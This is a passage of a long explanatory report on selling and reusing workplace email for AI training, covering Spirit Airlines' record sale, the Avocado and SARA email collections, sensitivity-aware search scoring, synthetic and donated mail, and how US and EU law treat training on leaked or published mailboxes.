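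In Spirit's case, the ombudsman considered the risks to the airline's 97 million customers and recommended approval. EconoTimes reports that she did not assess the risks to employees or third parties. Her role under the Code did not cover those risks. Lawyers at Patterson Belknap argue that the sale exposes gaps in the Code, particularly for employee information, according to Law360's *Data Sale In Spirit Bankruptcy Raises Novel Privacy Risks*.

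In the bankruptcy of Character.AI, which offered chatbot companions, customers rather than staff had written the records. They had obtained the service for personal purposes, so their names and email addresses fit the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personally identifiable information. In November 2026, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. The company says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults' chats would therefore stay with the service they were written for, under a new owner, whereas Spirit's messages are going to a company that will use them for something unrelated to running an airline. However, the Spirit agreement requires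 de-identification, while a chatbot service has to keep each conversation linked to its user.

### Did the protections overlook employees?

The flight attendants' union complained in its filing, quoted by Hong, that the August terms were designed to protect customers, although the contents were "disproportionately employee-facing". The schedule largely supports this complaint. Spirit withheld customer profiles, call recordings and complaints, but included personnel files going back to 1986. Those files covered 175,658 people, most of whom had presumably left years before the shutdown, since only about 17,000 people lost their jobs in it.

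The complaint is less convincing about the de-identification standard. The union's lawyer, Charles Rubio, argued that California's act "was built for customers". But the act defines a consumer as a California resident, and its protections have applied fully to employees since 2023. The sale agreement also excluded anything that counts as personal data under applicable law, not just information about consumers. On that reading, an agent that removed passengers' names but left employees' names would not have met the standard.

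Rubio's argument about confidentiality was better. He wrote that even without names, the records could reveal which crew bases generated grievances and what employees said to one another about their union. AirlineGeeks' *Flight Attendants Oppose Sale of Spirit’s Data to Google* quotes other examples from the filing, including disciplinary letters and requests for leave. The union pointed out that the August agreement didn't require anyone to look for such material.

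Google replied that it would receive no personal information. This addresses the concern that workers could be identified, but not the concern that an employer could learn how workers organise. Google sells software to airlines, and The Next Web notes that Google's cloud business signed a five-year partnership with Ryanair two days before the auction.

### What the unions won

In their letter, members of the U.S. Congress made six requests but did not ask Google and Spirit to abandon the sale. The requests are useful for judging the final terms.

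| Request in the letter | November terms |
|---|---|
| Leave out as much employee information as possible, including email and chats containing flight attendants' information | Partly met: personnel records are out, but most email and chats remain |
| Agree on a de-identification method with affected workers | Partly met: unions negotiated, and one helps to choose the reviewer |
| Give disciplinary, medical and pay records extra protection | Largely met by excluding them |
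| Have an independent reviewer check for confidential material, and limit later uses | Partly met: the review concerns the risk of identification |
| Ban profiling of identifiable groups of workers | At least partly met: Google may not profile employees |
| Leave out records of voluntary safety programmes | Apparently met: safety records are excluded |

The request about safety programmes was practical, because pilots and other staff report their own mistakes to these programmes voluntarily and may stop if they think the reports could end up elsewhere. The patients Nissenbaum describes may likewise hold back information if they fear leaks.

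These are much better terms than Enron's employees or RockYou's users got. The unions had lawyers, could follow the court filings, and delayed the sale by three months. Meta's staff also had some leverage. The Next Web reports that Meta tried to collect similar material from its employees and paused the programme after a revolt.

Still, the unions' agreement is not consent from the people in the records. Vasile mentions unions for pilots and flight attendants, who probably write less email than schedulers, managers and programmers. The employees whose messages are most useful for training office agents may therefore have had nobody negotiating for them. The same is true of most people who left before the shutdown, and of people outside the company, such as Keller's father.

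Outsiders also wrote some of the emails, and Spirit normally doesn't own the copyright in messages that suppliers or relatives sent to employees. Under the August agreement, Google mostly bore the risk of such problems. It took the data "as is" and waived any claim that the data infringed someone else's rights.

Nelson said her union would now seek contractual protections from all its employers, as well as new laws. In Washington state, Representative Mary Fosse is sponsoring a bill that would prohibit sales of workplace records even after de-identification. Fosse said current state law lets employers treat workers' messages "like scrap metal" (Wilkins, 2026, *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*). The bill would also protect non-union workers, who are the great majority.

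### The trade in failed companies' records

Smaller companies' sales of their records attract much less attention. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down. SimpleClosure began offering data sales in April 2026 and had handled more than 150 deals by October. Its chief executive said that 47% of the company's deals now include code or data. A competitor, Sunset, has a similar business that is growing fast.

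One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for his crypto startup's code and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data, including Slack messages. By comparison, Google is paying less than two cents for each of Spirit's emails and Teams records, even if the entire sale price is counted as payment for them.

When a startup closes without bankruptcy, there is no public auction notice, judge or ombudsman. Its employees may never learn of the sale, and they probably won't share in the money, which usually goes to senior creditors and investors. Spirit's flight attendants were in a similar position in August, when Nelson said the company still owed them for unused holiday and sick leave.

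Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, thinks employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but notes that no federal law bans such sales. A startup founder could ask for consent fairly easily, since the company might have a dozen employees and the founder probably still has their phone numbers. Spirit would have had to contact tens of thousands of people, though it had their addresses. Neither could easily reach everyone mentioned in the messages.

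The buyers include Surge AI, which uses workplace archives to build training environments. According to Nick Heiner, who runs that part of the business, one company's Slack messages alone can be worth more than another company's fuller archive if the conversations are varied and detailed. Archives from the most candid workplaces are therefore the most valuable, though a sale may also harm the staff of those workplaces most.

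It is still unclear how much better real archives are than synthetic ones. As of October 2026, no company had released a test comparing training on real-world data with the alternatives. One fair test would be to train identical agents in two simulated workplaces, one built from real records and the other from synthetic ones, then score both on tasks from a third company that neither had seen. If the agent trained on synthetic records did about as well, developers would have little reason to buy messages like Keller's.

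## The Avocado collection and other alternatives to open release

More than a decade before Google agreed to buy Spirit's messages, researchers at the University of Maryland obtained the email of another failed company from the firm that had wound it up. They released the collection in February 2015 under the pseudonym Avocado, with a licence that forbids users to quote the messages or name the company.

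*Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, Webber and colleagues, 2015) describes mail from 279 accounts at a defunct information technology company. Most belonged to employees, and the rest were shared or automatic accounts, such as one for a conference room. *Comparing Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of Sensitivity Classification* (Sayed, Mallekav and Oard) reports 938,035 messages and 325,506 attachments in the collection, nearly twice as many messages as in Carnegie Mellon's version of the Enron emails.

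### Permission from the liquidator

Operating companies rarely let researchers read large amounts of unvetted email. In *Archiving and Accessing Email from Failed Companies*, Kirsch, Oard and Vinjumur (2015) therefore looked to companies that had closed. When a venture-backed start-up fails, its board often hands it to a specialist firm that sells the remaining assets and pays the creditors outside bankruptcy court. One such firm, Sherwood Partners, had handled several hundred closures since late 1999. It had more than 7,000 boxes of old records and needed to get rid of some of them.

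The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement* names Sherwood as the collection's owner and states that Sherwood made it available for linguistic research and technology development. The consortium, based at the University of Pennsylvania, distributes the collection. The agreement mentions no permission from the employees who wrote the messages. Its terms are much stricter than those of any Enron download. A user may not:

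- share the collection with anyone, even a colleague
- reproduce any part of a message, however small, though invented examples are fine
- put work derived from the collection online, unless only colleagues who have signed the agreement can open it
- name the company, even in private, or speculate about who invested in it

Users must also get whatever training and approval their own organisation requires for research on human subjects. If they break the terms, Sherwood or the consortium can make them stop and destroy their copies. The user's organisation signs a separate agreement.

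These limits resemble a court's protective order and cover both who receives the email and what recipients do with it. The agreement allows machine learning, so a laboratory may train a model on the messages. It doesn't specify whether the trained model counts as derived work, so a cautious user would keep the model private.

The agreement gives Sherwood, but not the employees, a right to enforce it. Investors also got more protection than employees. The collection's makers left out the company's emails with its venture investors. To protect employees, they relied on the licence and what Kirsch and colleagues call "limited redaction".

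The pseudonym makes it harder for a stranger to trace a message to its writer. But former employees who don't know that Avocado is their old company have no reason to ask for anything to be removed. Users also aren't allowed to name the company, even in private, so a researcher could hardly contact those employees to ask for consent.

### How the limits affected research

*SARA*'s 2026 successor, *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information*, puts the price of Avocado at about $1,500. The Linguistic Data Consortium gives away some copies, including one in spring 2025 to a doctoral student in behavioural science. Under the consortium's general rule, set out in *LDC data and commercial technology development* (2020), non-member organisations may not use its data to develop or test commercial products.

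The ban on sharing also rules out crowdsourcing and studies in which outside volunteers read the messages. *SARA* gives the cost and the licence as reasons for building its collection on Enron's email instead. Avocado's employees gained some protection, but partly because researchers who wanted fewer restrictions used Enron employees' email.

### Labelling what a search should hide

Archives hold a lot of email that historians would like to read but nobody has had time to check for private matters. One solution is a search engine that finds relevant messages and withholds sensitive ones. To test such an engine, researchers need a set of searches and judgements of which messages are relevant to each search and which are sensitive.

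Only the people in Avocado's email could say what they considered sensitive, and researchers couldn't ask them, so annotators used two fictional people. "John Snibert" wants to donate his email to an archive because it documents his career, but he worries about messages concerning romantic partners, reviews of colleagues and company secrets. "Holly Palmer" is reluctant to donate hers, which contains family matters and receipts with credit card numbers. The annotators judged whether the persona would let each message appear in search results. The persona stood for the sender if an employee had sent the message, and for the recipient if it came from outside. Neither persona stood for a third party, such as the man in hospital from the opening example.

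*SARA* uses 1,702 Enron emails that Berkeley students had sorted into categories for a class. It counts purely personal messages and personal messages in a professional context as sensitive. Crowdworkers then judged whether emails were relevant to 50 topics. The 2026 collection is far larger because a model did most of the labelling.

| Collection | Emails labelled | Who judged sensitivity | Sensitive |
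|---|---|---|---|
| Avocado, as John Snibert | 3,045 | Annotators imagining his wishes | 1,485 (49%) |
| Avocado, as Holly Palmer | 2,869 | Annotators imagining her wishes | 493 (17%) |
| *SARA*, 2024 | 1,702 | Students | 211 (12%) |
| *SARA*'s successor, 2026 | 129,821 | Mostly a model trained on the students' labels | 17,311 (13%) |

The two Avocado sets mostly cover different topics, so the personas explain only part of the gap between them. Still, what annotators label "sensitive" depends heavily on whose wishes they have in mind.

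Sayed and colleagues had objected to using crowdworkers for this kind of labelling, because the point of the research is to keep sensitive messages from strangers. *SARA* replies that the emails were already public and that former staff could have asked for removal. This overlooks how much easier the labels make it to find private emails. Anyone who downloads the 2026 collection can sort by sensitivity label instead of searching through half a million emails. To illustrate what "sensitive" means, the 2026 paper also prints a message that names a couple and mentions their son's illness, whereas Avocado's licence would have required an invented example.

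### A score for finding and withholding

Both groups of researchers use a score that adds points for relevant results and subtracts them for sensitive ones. The result in position *i* contributes *g*/log₂(*i* + 1) − *c*, where *g* is the gain from a relevant message, which counts for less further down the list, and *c* is the penalty for a sensitive one. The score is the sum over all the results shown.

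Suppose someone searches the energy company's mail to find out why a delivery was late, and the engine shows three of these four messages:

- the analyst's apology, which is highly relevant (*g* = 2) but mentions her colleague's operation
- a dispatch note, also highly relevant (*g* = 2)
- a reminder about the delivery, partly relevant (*g* = 1)
- a canteen menu, irrelevant (*g* = 0)

The 2026 paper recommends setting the penalty to the highest relevance total a list could reach, which here is 2 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or about 3.76. The last column shows the score rescaled so that the best possible list gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

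| Results, in order | Relevance | Penalty | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, dispatch note, reminder | 3.76 | 3.76 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Dispatch note, reminder, menu | 2.63 | 0 | 2.63 | 1.00 |
| Menu, reminder, dispatch note | 1.63 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.79 |
| Menu, reminder, apology | 1.63 | 3.76 | −2.13 | 0.00 |

The first list would be ideal for an ordinary search engine, but under this score it does worse than a badly ordered list that leaves out the apology.

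High scores can be misleading when a search returns ten results instead of three. On the 2026 collection, an ordinary keyword search scored 0.90 even though it showed about seven sensitive emails for every ten searches. The worst possible list would contain ten sensitive emails, so each one shown lowers the score by only about a tenth of the scale. The penalty is the same whether the email contains a wedding invitation or a diagnosis.

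Adding a filter to that search reduced the sensitive emails returned to about three for every ten searches and raised the score to 0.95. But the labels used to measure these results are unreliable. When the researchers tested their labelling model against the students' judgements, it found 53% of the sensitive emails, and fewer than half of the emails it flagged were sensitive. The filter was a model of the same type, trained on the labelling model's output. It did far better than several general language models from 2024 that had only been given instructions, but this may be partly because it makes the same mistakes as the labelling model. In the 2024 collection, which people had labelled, simple filters raised the score only from 0.71 to 0.73, while a perfect filter would have raised it to 0.86.

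The Avocado results are better evidence because people judged every message. Sayed and colleagues combined two classifiers and flagged a message if either labelled it sensitive. This caught 94% of the messages that John would have withheld but only 80% of those Holly would have withheld. They also found that a search engine trained to weigh relevance and sensitivity together scored higher than one that filtered its results afterwards.

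### The case for retiring Enron

Lawyers and software companies also use the Enron emails to demonstrate and test tools for searching records in discovery. In *Still on Dial-Up*, Craig Ball (2025) argues that they should stop. Ball is general counsel of EDRM, the group that used to distribute the emails, though the opinion is his own. He objects mainly to the emails' age and format. They predate smartphones, Slack, Teams and the practice of sending links to shared files instead of attachments. A tool that works well on them may fail on a modern company's records.

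Ball raises privacy mainly to explain why nobody will release a successor. He thinks newer privacy laws and harder-fought litigation make another open release of a company's mailboxes virtually impossible. Spirit's sale is consistent with his view, because its messages are going to one buyer after de-identification.

He also explains why people keep using Enron's email. It is free, lawful to use, large and familiar, and it has the untidiness of real correspondence. Researchers can also share labels and ready-made search indexes built on it, as *SARA* did.

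The format argument is convincing for software that has to process today's files, but weaker for tests of whether a model understands what colleagues tell each other, which has changed less since 2001. Newer email would also make the privacy problem worse, because more of the people in it would still be working together. Ball, for example, gives his students about 50,000 emails stolen from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, because their format is more modern. He admits that this is "ethically and legally fraught". It is a step backwards on consent, since FERC at least had legal authority to publish.

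For the longer term, Ball proposes synthetic email, government records released on request, and de-identified messages from corporate donors. He mistakenly cites Avocado as an example of synthetic data, though real employees wrote its emails.

### Synthetic mail

The British government chose synthetic email for a project to sort its backlog of old messages. The Government Digital Service's *How we used AI to help government manage its email backlog* (2026) explains that real messages contain personal and legally protected material, so experimenting on them would be risky. The project team built Tiger Heron, which uses language models to write realistic government emails, and used these emails to test Cuckoo, a tool that groups messages by topic so that staff don't have to open each one.

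With synthetic mail, developers can include chat, calendars and linked files, publish everything, and know exactly which messages contain a secret because they put it there. But a generator asked for an email about a late delivery will probably keep to that subject and not mention, for example, that a colleague is in hospital. Passing remarks like this are the most important thing for a privacy filter to catch. Developers can ask the generator to include them, but then the test contains only the kinds of secret they thought of. They should also check the output for real names and addresses that the model has memorised.

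The Government Digital Service reported no comparison between Tiger Heron's emails and real ones, so it is unclear how well Cuckoo would sort an actual inbox. Results on substitute data may not carry over to real email. Sayed and colleagues tested the same classifiers on Avocado and on public medical abstracts, treating two groups of diseases as if they were sensitive. A neural network beat a simpler statistical method on the abstracts, but the simpler method won for both personas on Avocado, so someone who had tested only on the abstracts would have chosen the worse classifier for the email. The researchers think the results differed because they had over 250,000 abstracts for training but only about 2,000 emails, so the type of text may not be the cause.

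A method used for the 2026 collection could settle the question for synthetic mail. For that collection, 56 search systems were ranked once by crowdworkers' relevance judgements and once by a language model's, to see whether the model could replace the crowdworkers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82. A researcher with a licence for Avocado could likewise rank several tools on synthetic mail and on Avocado. If the rankings were much the same, developers could choose between tools without using real people's email.

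### Mail from volunteers

Donated mail keeps the passing remarks and half-finished conversations, and its donors can know what they are agreeing to, but it is hard to collect enough of it. *Searching Personal Collections* (Bendersky, Metzler and colleagues, 2025) describes decades of research on how people organise their files and messages. One study of email had 20 participants, another of email, files and bookmarks had 31, and an early test of automatic sorting used three personal datasets. Taking part can also change people's habits, as in one study where two of eight participants began organising their files differently because the research had made them think about it. These studies are too small to establish whether a language model trained on donated mail would do as well as one trained on Enron's.

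A donor also can't consent for the people they write to. Suppose a project keeps a conversation only if everyone in it agrees, and each person independently has a 60% chance of agreeing. The project would keep 36% of conversations between two people but 8% of those among five. The resulting dataset would underrepresent large group discussions, which are often the hardest for an agent to follow. It would also still mention third parties who hadn't consented, unless the project asked them too or removed references to them.

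Ball's corporate donors would solve the problem of size, but a company that donates its staff's messages gives permission only as their custodian, as Sherwood did. A developer could instead ask a whole team in advance for permission to record a month of their work messages, and pay them for it. The team would probably write more carefully than Enron's staff did, and could leave out anything they didn't want a stranger to read.

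## What the law asks for in place of consent

American law does not require anyone to ask a whole team for permission to record its messages, and European law does not usually expect it. In the United States, whether someone may reuse private records depends mostly on who owns them and how they became public. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, anyone who uses personal data needs a legal ground. Consent is one of six main grounds, and regulators doubt that employees can give it freely.

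Suppose a hacker copies 40 employees' mailboxes from an American logistics company with an office in California, and someone posts them on a dataset site as a "corporate email corpus". Two developers, one in San Francisco and one in Paris, download the corpus to fine-tune an email assistant. In one message, an analyst in the California office apologises for a late delivery and mentions that a colleague is in hospital.

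### Work email in the United States

An employer usually owns the copyright in its staff's email, so the logistics company, not the analyst, could sue over the copying of her message.

Staff also have little privacy from their employer in work email. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bans unauthorised access to stored messages, but exempts whoever provides the email service, which is often the employer. In *Smyth v. Pillsbury* (1996), a federal court in Pennsylvania found that an employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in messages he sent his supervisor on the company's system, even though the company had allegedly promised staff that their email would stay confidential.

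Courts give more protection to messages an employee sends to their own lawyer. *In re Asia Global Crossing* (2005) concerned a bankrupt company whose trustee wanted such messages from the company's server. The judge asked whether the company had banned personal use, whether it monitored email, whether others had a right of access, and whether staff knew about these policies.

These cases were about an employer or trustee reading messages, and they don't settle whether it may sell those messages. An employee who accepts that her manager might check her email for misconduct hasn't agreed to having it sold to an AI developer.

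### Court files and government records

In *Nixon v. Warner Communications* (1978), the Supreme Court recognised a general right to inspect and copy court records. Judges can limit this right to prevent improper uses such as promoting scandal. The right doesn't extend to everything the parties exchange in discovery, so courts can impose protective orders like the one covering the ChatGPT logs.

Since 2007, federal rules have also required people who file documents in civil cases to cut Social Security and account numbers to their last four digits, give only the year of a birth date, and use initials for children. The rules don't require them to remove a mention of someone's surgery.

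In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled on the gathering of scattered public records. Journalists had used the Freedom of Information Act to request the FBI's file of arrests and convictions on Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. Much of the information in such files was already public in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court let the FBI withhold the file because a computerised summary would destroy the "practical obscurity" that protected people while the records were scattered. It added that the Act exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and that Medico's record would reveal little about the FBI.

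This reasoning applies well to AI search tools like those for the Epstein files. But the decision concerned what an agency may refuse to release, and it doesn't stop a private company from compiling records that are already public. It also gave Enron's employees no way to stop FERC from releasing their emails, because under *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) the Act's exemptions are optional for agencies.

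### Publishing stolen material and training on it

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) is the leading case on publishing material that someone else obtained illegally. An unknown person recorded a mobile phone call between two teachers' union officials in Pennsylvania during pay negotiations. On the call, one of them talked about blowing off people's front porches. A radio host broadcast the recording, and the officials sued him under federal wiretapping law. The Supreme Court ruled six to three for the host. He had played no part in the interception, he had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call concerned a public issue.

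The case is a poor defence for training on a leaked mailbox. The majority treated disclosing a recording as speech, but regarded the law's separate ban on *using* one as a rule about conduct. It quoted examples of illegal use, including a company using an intercepted message about a rival to create a competing product. Training an email assistant looks more like that than like a broadcast. The Court also left open whether its ruling would protect the disclosure of trade secrets or "domestic gossip", and most of a mailbox has no stronger claim to protection than those.

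The developer's best reply is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using pharmacy records for marketing and described creating and spreading information as speech. But the pharmacies in that case had obtained the records lawfully.

The developer in San Francisco may not need a free speech defence against the analyst. Computer crime laws punish the hacker, but generally not a stranger who later downloads the files. Claims over private facts usually require the defendant to have publicised those facts, which training alone doesn't do.

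The company whose emails were stolen has better claims. Federal trade secret law covers people who use a secret they have reason to know was stolen. In copyright law, the emails' unpublished status weighs against fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge found in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. By the same logic, a developer could be liable for keeping the stolen mailbox even if the training were lawful.

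### California's rules on employees and public information

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the analyst can ask a business what data it holds about her, have errors corrected and stop it from selling the data. The Act treats the contents of someone's email as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient. A 2024 amendment confirmed that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. But the Act covers only for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as handling the data of 100,000 Californians or households, so it doesn't apply to most academic dataset makers.

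The Act also exempts publicly available information, including anything lawfully available from government records. That exemption probably covers the Enron emails FERC published, but it shouldn't cover the logistics company's mailbox, because nobody made it public lawfully.

Even so, the analyst has little power over the developer. California's right to deletion covers data that a business collected *from* the person, but this developer got her email from a dataset site. Individuals can sue under the Act only over certain security breaches, and state authorities enforce the rest. If she sued over such a breach, she would be suing the logistics company for failing to protect its data.

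The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes gone further. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app that had misled its users about face recognition, to delete models built with their photos. The San Francisco developer made no promises to the analyst, so the agency would probably have to argue that training on stolen email is unfair in itself.

### Why European employers can't simply ask

Recital 43 of the GDPR (reproduced in DPO Centre's *Recital 43*) rules out consent as a ground for using a person's data where there is a clear imbalance between that person and the organisation using it. The *WP29 opinion on data processing at work*, from the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU regulators, applies this to employment and concludes that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent". According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,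 employees need to be confident that refusing won't affect their current or future employment.

Employee consent can still be valid. AKD's *Litigation Chamber rules on validity of employee consent under GDPR* describes a case in which a data protection authority decided that employees had agreed freely despite the imbalance of power between them and their employer. The general rule against relying on employee consent protects staff from pressure to agree, but it also gives employers a reason to choose a legal ground that doesn't involve asking them.

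In *AI system development* (2026), CNIL, the French data protection authority, acknowledges that consent is often impossible to obtain for a dataset downloaded from the internet, because the developer has no contact with the people in it. Private companies therefore usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis.

### The three-step test

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explained how legitimate interests apply to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A developer has to pass three steps:

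1. **Interest.** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. **Necessity.** There must be no less intrusive way to achieve it. The Paris developer would have to explain why synthetic or licensed email wouldn't do.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest.

In the third step, regulators consider what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include where the data came from, whether the person has any relationship with the developer, and whether they know their data is online. The analyst wrote to one colleague, has never dealt with the Paris developer, and may not know about the leak, so all three facts count against using her email.

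The EDPB suggests safeguards that can shift the balance, including replacing names with invented ones, waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people can object, and offering an unconditional opt-out. These would help a developer using a lawfully published corpus more than one using a stolen mailbox. CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* first requires the interest to be "manifestly lawful", and a plan that depends on stolen email may not meet that requirement.

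University researchers can sometimes use another legal ground. For *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, Abramova and Böhme (2023) wanted to survey customers of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, after a leak exposed about 272,000 of them. They couldn't ask for permission to use people's email addresses without first using the addresses. They relied instead on the public interest and the freedom of research, with approval from an ethics board and their university's data protection officer. They erased everything except the addresses, sent each selected person one invitation, asked for consent to the survey itself, and deleted the data afterwards. A company fine-tuning a commercial assistant could hardly claim the same ground, and it would want to keep the contents of the messages, which are the most intrusive part.

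### New purposes and sensitive details

When an organisation reuses data for a purpose it hadn't told people about, and has neither their consent nor a law authorising the reuse, it must check that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. In *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), CNIL lists the factors: the link between the purposes, the context and people's expectations, the sensitivity of the data, the possible consequences, and any safeguards.

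The test would be a serious obstacle to a sale like Spirit's in Europe, because training another company's AI has little connection with running flights. The airline's best argument would be that it had removed identifying details before the transfer.

CNIL presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, if it follows the GDPR's other rules and nobody uses the results to make decisions about the people concerned. It rejects the argument that machine learning deserves the same presumption because it counts as statistics. A buyer who relies on consent that the seller collected must be able to prove that people gave it, and a contract clause in which the seller says they did is not enough.

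Information about health has stronger protection than ordinary personal data because it belongs to a special category, along with information about political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sex life. Processing such data is banned unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one. The most obvious exceptions are that the person gave explicit consent or clearly made the information public himself. Neither applies just because a colleague mentioned his operation in an email. Almost any real company's mailbox contains some sensitive data, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meta Platforms v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that a single sensitive item can bring a whole batch of data under the ban if the items can't be separated when they are collected.

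### A dataset from a breach

CNIL's advice on leaked datasets is direct. A developer may not reuse one that is manifestly unlawful, and CNIL gives a data leak as its example. Someone who downloads such a dataset may even commit the French offence of concealment, which covers handling the proceeds of a crime. The developer doesn't have to investigate every possible fault, but CNIL recommends four checks:

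| Recommended check | Leaked mailbox | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| The description gives the source | No, only "corporate email corpus" | Yes, in most versions |
| The dataset doesn't obviously come from a crime, and no authority has ordered its deletion or banned its use | Fails once the developer learns of the hack | Passes, since FERC had legal authority to publish |
| There is no clear doubt that it is lawful | Fails | Arguable |
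| It contains no sensitive data, or the developer has made further checks | Fails without further checks | Needs further checks, because people mention their health |

The RockYou list would fail the second check, and the FTC's order to delete children's data makes its position worse still.

These rules apply to the Paris developer even though the logistics company and its staff are American. According to CNIL's *Regulations on the protection of personal data*, the GDPR covers a developer established in the EU that reuses a dataset created outside the EU about people outside the EU, if the work is part of its EU business.

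The United Kingdom kept the three-step test after leaving the EU. Its Data Protection Act 2018 also makes it an offence to knowingly obtain or keep personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it (the controller). The offence therefore depends on the logistics company's consent, not the analyst's. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations skip the balancing step for a few purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, but not for AI training.

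### Models trained on unlawful data

Suppose the Paris developer trains the assistant anyway. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

| What happens next | Effect of the unlawful training |
|---|---|
| The developer runs a model that still contains personal data | Regulators decide case by case, and the unlawful training can count against the later use |
| Another company runs it | That company should have checked the model's origins, including whether the data came from a breach |
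| The developer makes the model truly anonymous first | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, though regulators can still act over the training |

Regulators can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided the order is proportionate. They can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

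The third situation could let a developer use stolen email and keep the resulting product, but the standard for anonymity is high. The chance of getting personal data out of the model, whether by deliberate extraction or through ordinary queries, has to be insignificant. GPT-J, which produced hundreds of real Enron addresses from an empty email header, would have trouble meeting that standard.

### Changes under negotiation in the EU

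In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to let companies rely on legitimate interests to train and operate AI, subject to conditions, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text circulated among member states in May 2026 deleted that provision. The Council of the EU restored it in the position it announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026).

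The Council's text is not yet law. Negotiations can't begin until the Parliament adopts its own position, which Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects it to do in February 2027. The amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect in July 2026 are a separate measure.

The new Article 88 bis would name AI development and operation as activities that legitimate interests can support. noyb, a privacy campaign group, argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail, and calls the change "digital expropriation". Cornelißen disagrees about the effect because the balancing test is part of the legitimate interests ground and so would still apply. Cornelißen's reading seems better, though regulators might find it harder to reject an AI company's case once the law names its activity with approval. noyb correctly notes that the right to object, which the Council presents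 as a safeguard, already exists.

Two other parts of the Council's text would matter more for office email. One would allow sensitive details to remain in training data if they were there incidentally and the developer had not sought them. The other would require a developer who found any to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. The mention of the man's operation might fit the exception for incidental details, but no exception covers it today.

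Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would also stop being personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. A buyer in Google's position could then argue that the GDPR didn't cover its use of the data. The argument would fail if the buyer could identify people from the messages themselves, perhaps from a schedule change on a particular Thursday.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb lists Germany among the member states that supported it.

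### Where the two systems differ

| Question about the leaked mailbox | San Francisco | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer need a legal ground for using people's data? | No general requirement | Yes, before starting |
| Who has the best claim against the developer? | The logistics company | The company and the people in the messages |
| Can the man in hospital have the message deleted? | Probably not | Yes, if the use is unlawful |
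| Could an authority order the model's deletion? | Possibly, if it proved an unfair or deceptive practice | Yes, if proportionate |

Both systems give a careful developer good reasons to avoid the stolen mailbox. They differ more if a regulator has lawfully published the mailbox, as FERC published Enron's. In San Francisco, publication probably takes the messages outside California's privacy act, and the company's copyright becomes the main obstacle. In Paris, the messages remain personal data. The developer still has to pass the three-step test, deal with the health details, and respect people's right to object, although the lawful source makes its case much easier to make.

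### Would a disclosure rule reveal the mailbox?

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of public generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they include personal information. The law counts fine-tuning and testing as training, so the San Francisco developer has to publish one.

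However, AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of the training data, and "publicly available business correspondence" might be an acceptable description of the source. Developers must also disclose whether the data includes personal information. For the leaked mailbox, the answer should be yes. For the Enron emails, it could be no, because AB 2013 uses the privacy act's definition, which exempts government records. A developer could then report that its training data contained no personal information even though it included thousands of people's private email.

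The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template the Commission published in July 2025. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027. They must name each large public dataset, defined as one that makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of data. Smaller datasets need only a general description. If a provider used 10 terabytes of public text datasets, it would have to name only those above 300 gigabytes. The fullest Enron collection, at a little over 100 gigabytes, would be below that threshold, and so would 40 mailboxes. A provider that trained on the Pile might have to name it, but not the Enron emails inside it.

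The Paris developer may not have to publish a summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The duty also covers only training data, so a company that used the mailbox only as a benchmark wouldn't have to mention it.

The GDPR gives people a more precise way to trace their data. According to datenschutz notizen, CNIL recommends that a developer reusing a dataset name the source in the information it gives to the people concerned. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* notes that individuals can also ask a developer for any available information on where it got their data. But they have to suspect that the developer has it, and the man in hospital would have no reason to write to a company in Paris.

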